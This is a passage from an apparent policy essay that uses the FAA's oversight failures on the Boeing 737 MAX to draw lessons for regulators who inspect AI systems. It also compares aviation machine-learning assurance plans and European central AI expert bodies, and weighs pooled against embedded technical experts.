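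Boeing's authorized employees could have alerted the FAA, but under company procedures they were supposed to try to settle problems inside the unit before involving FAA experts. If one did speak to the FAA, the unit expected a summary of the conversation. The inspector general also documented that Boeing managers pressured these employees to approve work without enough time to review it.

Better-informed specialists might have prevented the crashes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. MCAS used the stabilizer in a new way, to change how the controls felt to the pilot, and the review thought that engineers who knew the details would have demanded a separate analysis. But the reviewers knew in hindsight which of the plane's many systems to read about, while the FAA's engineers had to choose among all of them.

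Events after the first crash give some reason for caution. The FAA's engineers examined MCAS in detail, and some of them saw a full description for the first time. They reported that an independent reviewer of Boeing's safety assessment could not have fully understood how the system worked. Their report was still going through management when the second plane crashed, more than four months after the first. Boeing was redesigning the software at the time, but airlines were still flying the planes.

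According to DOT OIG, the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, so following it more strictly would not have helped much. For AI, a regulator could require a single up-to-date description of each high-risk system that marks every change since the last approval. It could also name one official who has to understand the whole system, including how people will use it. Neither measure needs a large staff, although the official would need enough authority to delay an approval.

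### What changed after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and penalizes managers who interfere with employees acting for the FAA. The FAA must also examine a company's assumptions about how pilots will respond before delegating decisions on critical design features. According to FAA testimony, Congress has since extended parts of the law and added yearly training for the company employees who act for the FAA.

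The law also set up an expert panel to review delegation. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The FAA agreed with all of them. The inspector general made 14 recommendations in its 2021 report and still lists two as open on its website. One is to update the rule on changed products to cover new technology in older designs, a central problem with MCAS.

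In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. This manufacturing failure drew attention to the general inspectors. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that these inspectors had carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when FAA policy required 54, but that the extra audits had not resolved the problems.

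Inspectors largely chose what to audit, and a senior official said they tended to pick processes they already knew. They rarely visited outside the first shift on weekdays, so they could not see tasks that Boeing did at quieter times, such as pressurizing the aircraft. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes. Even if 300 audits had each covered ten processes with no repeats, the inspectors would have reached fewer than half. The FAA could not say which processes they had reached, because its database recorded a process only if the inspector found something wrong.

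Officials in Gujarat who chose which plants to visit did better than random selection, so inspectors' hunches can be useful. But FAA inspectors who followed their experience may have kept returning to what they understood. An inspector from a data protection office might likewise check an AI system's consent forms on every visit but not its error rates.

The inspectors also had trouble seeing patterns in what they did find. They recorded 107 failures in inspection and testing at the 737 factory and classed only three as systemic. One they classed as isolated was a fault in work instructions that Boeing used on every plane. Boeing did not have to look for the root cause of an isolated failure. The FAA's software had no easy way to find similar earlier cases, so inspectors relied on memory.

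When Boeing did supply a root cause, the FAA sometimes accepted one that explained little. At least three times, it accepted "[p]rogram mindset institutionalized inertia in the inherited legacy build process mindset". AI inspectors may well receive similarly uninformative explanations about model drift.

A more useful clue was in the records of first article inspections, which check whether a production process can make a part to its design. Only one of the 787's seven fuselage sections had a complete inspection on file, and it was the only section without reported manufacturing errors. This could be a coincidence, since even if the two facts were unrelated, there would be a one in seven chance (about 14%) that both would be true of the same section. Still, the FAA didn't require inspectors to read these records, and its manager for 787 production didn't know that most were missing.

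After the crashes, the FAA took back from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates, for all new 737 MAX planes in November 2019 and for all new 787s in February 2022. In 2024, DOT OIG found no criteria for deciding when Boeing should regain that authority. It also found that FAA managers had asked to expand the powers of Boeing's unit without knowing about ongoing investigations into pressure on the unit's members. In late September 2025, the FAA let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, with Boeing and FAA staff alternating weeks.

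Inspectors of airline maintenance have more basic problems. *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* (Behm, 2026) reports that a third of the inspector posts at the office that oversees United Airlines were vacant. The FAA's policy is to postpone an inspection if nobody can do it on site. But inspectors told auditors that managers had instructed them to work remotely instead, according to *After United flights roll off tarmac, lose tires* (Yamat, 2026). The FAA then treated the results in its risk models as if someone had been there.

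AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United* reports that some inspectors did not know they could ask United for safety records. A short lesson on their existing powers could therefore help more than an advanced course. Remote work may do less harm when inspectors oversee AI, since an agency can analyze a file of decisions from anywhere, but an inspector still has to visit to learn whether staff read the output.

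### How aviation regulators plan to assess machine learning

Engineers normally show that aircraft software is safe by writing down what it should do and tracing each requirement to the code and tests that satisfy it. This tracing fails for machine learning because nobody writes the rules that a trained model follows. A camera system that finds runways learns to recognize them from pictures, and none of its code describes what a runway looks like.

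Testing alone can't fill the gap. Aviation rules generally expect a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours. If a system runs for n hours without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. To demonstrate one in a billion, the manufacturer would need

n ≈ 3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

which would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years.

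The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore wants evidence about how developers build a model as well as how it performs. Its 2024 concept paper sorts AI systems into three levels by how much they take over: those that assist a person, those that work in a team with a person, and those that act more independently. For the first two levels, it proposes "learning assurance". A developer would define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the training and test data cover them, test the model on new data, and check that the installed version behaves like the trained one. EASA began turning these ideas into formal rules with a proposal in November 2025.

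A reviewer could use this approach without understanding every value inside a model. If the operating conditions include snow but only 40 of the 100,000 runways in the test data are snowy, the reviewer can ask whether the system was tested enough in snow. The approach might also have helped with MCAS, though MCAS involved no machine learning. Its expansion from high speeds to nearly all speeds changed its operating conditions, and that change would have been harder to overlook if the approval had depended on those conditions.

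The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in use. Models that keep learning are harder to approve because the version in the air may differ from the one engineers tested. The FAA prefers to start with lower-risk uses and learn from them before moving to riskier ones.

Both agencies recognize that their staff need to learn about AI, and they plan training and research. They also expect to draw on outside standards bodies and universities. Neither appears to have published a test of whether its engineers can find a planted fault in a machine-learning submission. EASA's method produces a lot of documents, and the 737 MAX showed that reviewers can miss the important part of a large file. A trial with a few deliberately flawed submissions would show whether reviewers notice, for example, that the test data include pictures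 the model saw in training.

### Central expert bodies for AI

European governments have started to build central teams that other regulators can consult about AI or digital platforms. These teams differ in whether they can act on what they find.

| Body | Approximate size | Powers | How a frontline authority gets help |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEReN, France's expert center for digital regulation | 20 to 30 staff | Analyzes platforms and algorithms; cannot impose fines | Asks for a joint project or technical support |
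| AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency | 55 planned staff | Supervises AI itself | Shares or passes on a case |
| Coordination center at Germany's network agency, the Bundesnetzagentur | Part of an agency with about 3,000 staff | Coordinates; the agency itself can check products and act on violations | Asks the center for technical advice |
| European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency | About 30 staff at its launch in 2023 | Provides analysis to the European Commission, which can investigate and fine | Goes through the Commission |
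| The EU's scientific panel on AI | Up to 60 independent experts | Advises, and can alert the EU's AI Office to serious risks from general-purpose models | Requests advice, possibly for a fee |

PEReN is the closest to a pure pool of experts. Its data scientists work for ministries and regulators of competition, broadcasting, privacy and other fields, which keep their own legal powers. It worked with France's privacy regulator on a prototype that checks the age of a website's visitors without revealing who they are. The project showed technical skill but did not test whether PEReN can find a violation that the regulator had overlooked.

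Germany combines central and local expertise. Bundesnetzagentur's *Market surveillance* explains that inspectors of medical devices, machinery and similar products are expected to take on AI in their own fields. The agency will coordinate supervision in areas with no existing inspectors, such as AI in critical infrastructure.

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, in Seville, supports the Commission's investigations of very large platforms and search engines. Its scientists can use data that the Commission has the power to demand. The centre does not usually work for national inspectors, so an inspector who is suspicious of a hiring tool would more naturally turn to the scientific panel. Marcelin notes that the panel advises national market surveillance authorities at their request, but its members do this work alongside other jobs.

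None of these bodies appears to have published a case in which it found an AI failure that a frontline authority had examined and missed. That isn't strong evidence against them, since most are new, investigations are often confidential, and regulators have little reason to publicize their own misses. But the justification for their budgets is currently a plausible idea rather than a record of detection. They could start building that record by re-examining a random sample of the systems that inspectors have passed and publishing the number of new failures without naming the firms.

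### Pooled or embedded experts

A pooled expert works in a central team and serves many inspectors, while an embedded expert works every day inside one of their offices. Pooling makes better use of scarce experts because busy periods in one office coincide with quiet ones elsewhere. Suppose ten agencies each have one expert, who can handle ten AI cases a year, and each agency receives eight on average. If cases arrive at random, some agencies will get more than ten while experts at others have time to spare. Across all ten agencies, about four of the 80 cases will go unexamined each year. A central team of the same ten experts would almost never have to turn a case away.

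Embedding experts in agencies could still catch more failures if it brings more of them to an expert's attention. As an invented example, suppose the ten agencies have a total of 400 failures a year and inspectors refer 20%, or 80, to the central team. Embedded experts overhear odd stories and see files that nobody would have sent to another city, so perhaps 25%, or 100, reach them. Because some experts would have too many cases in some years, they would handle about 87 of these. Even a small improvement in recognition can therefore outweigh the efficiency of a pool.

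The best evidence for embedding comes from the US consumer finance bureau, whose examiners worked in teams with data scientists and found disparities in credit card lending that no single file would have shown. The bureau did not also try pooling its experts, so its results do not prove that embedding works better. But the teams seem to have had the main advantages of embedding, since they combined examiners who knew how lending worked and could demand the data with data scientists who knew what to calculate.

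Sector knowledge matters because an error rate doesn't show how serious the errors are. A machine-learning expert might approve of an AI scribe with 99% accuracy without noticing, as a nurse could, that most of its errors are in doses. Similarly, software engineers could have confirmed that MCAS on the 737 MAX did what Boeing specified, but judging whether the specification was safe required knowledge of how airline pilots behave.

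Embedded experts can become isolated, though. The FAA's two technical staff per Boeing program knew their subject well but had little time, and the inspector general found that schedules drove their office's culture. An expert whose manager wants an approval by Friday may find it hard to ask for another month of tests. Embedded knowledge is also lost when people leave. Behm says that after managers changed at the FAA office that oversees SkyWest Airlines, the agency lost institutional knowledge and took longer to resolve violations.

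A central team can more easily remember failures across sectors. It could notice that a faulty speech-recognition model in a hospital's AI scribe also transcribes calls for an insurer. But the team would need a searchable record as well as a shared office. The FAA had one national system for violations, but its inspectors still could not easily tell whether they had seen a problem before. The record should include the model and version, the conditions in which it failed, who noticed and how, and the vendor's explanation at the time.

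The choice should also depend on the industry. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies take part in every stage of aviation audits, from designing them to judging the evidence. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge security information under public supervision. Stein and colleagues associate greater public involvement with severe risks, sensitive information and high costs of checking a company's claims. They also advise public bodies to build skill by carrying out audits. A central team that only writes guidance would get little such practice.

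An agency with enough cases could embed one or two experts in each office that often encounters AI, such as the offices that oversee credit, hiring or medical devices. The central team could keep the record of failures, lend staff for rare and difficult tests, and employ the embedded experts so that local managers don't control their promotions. Offices with only a few cases a year would have to rely on the central team, which could send someone on a sample of their routine visits.

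The agency could also test the arrangement by randomly choosing which regional offices get an embedded expert first, while the others continue to call the central team. After a year, outside analysts who did not know which offices had an expert would re-examine a random sample of AI systems from both groups. The agency should compare the share of failures that each group missed. The number of referrals would be misleading, because an embedded expert may settle many cases informally, without anyone filling in a form.
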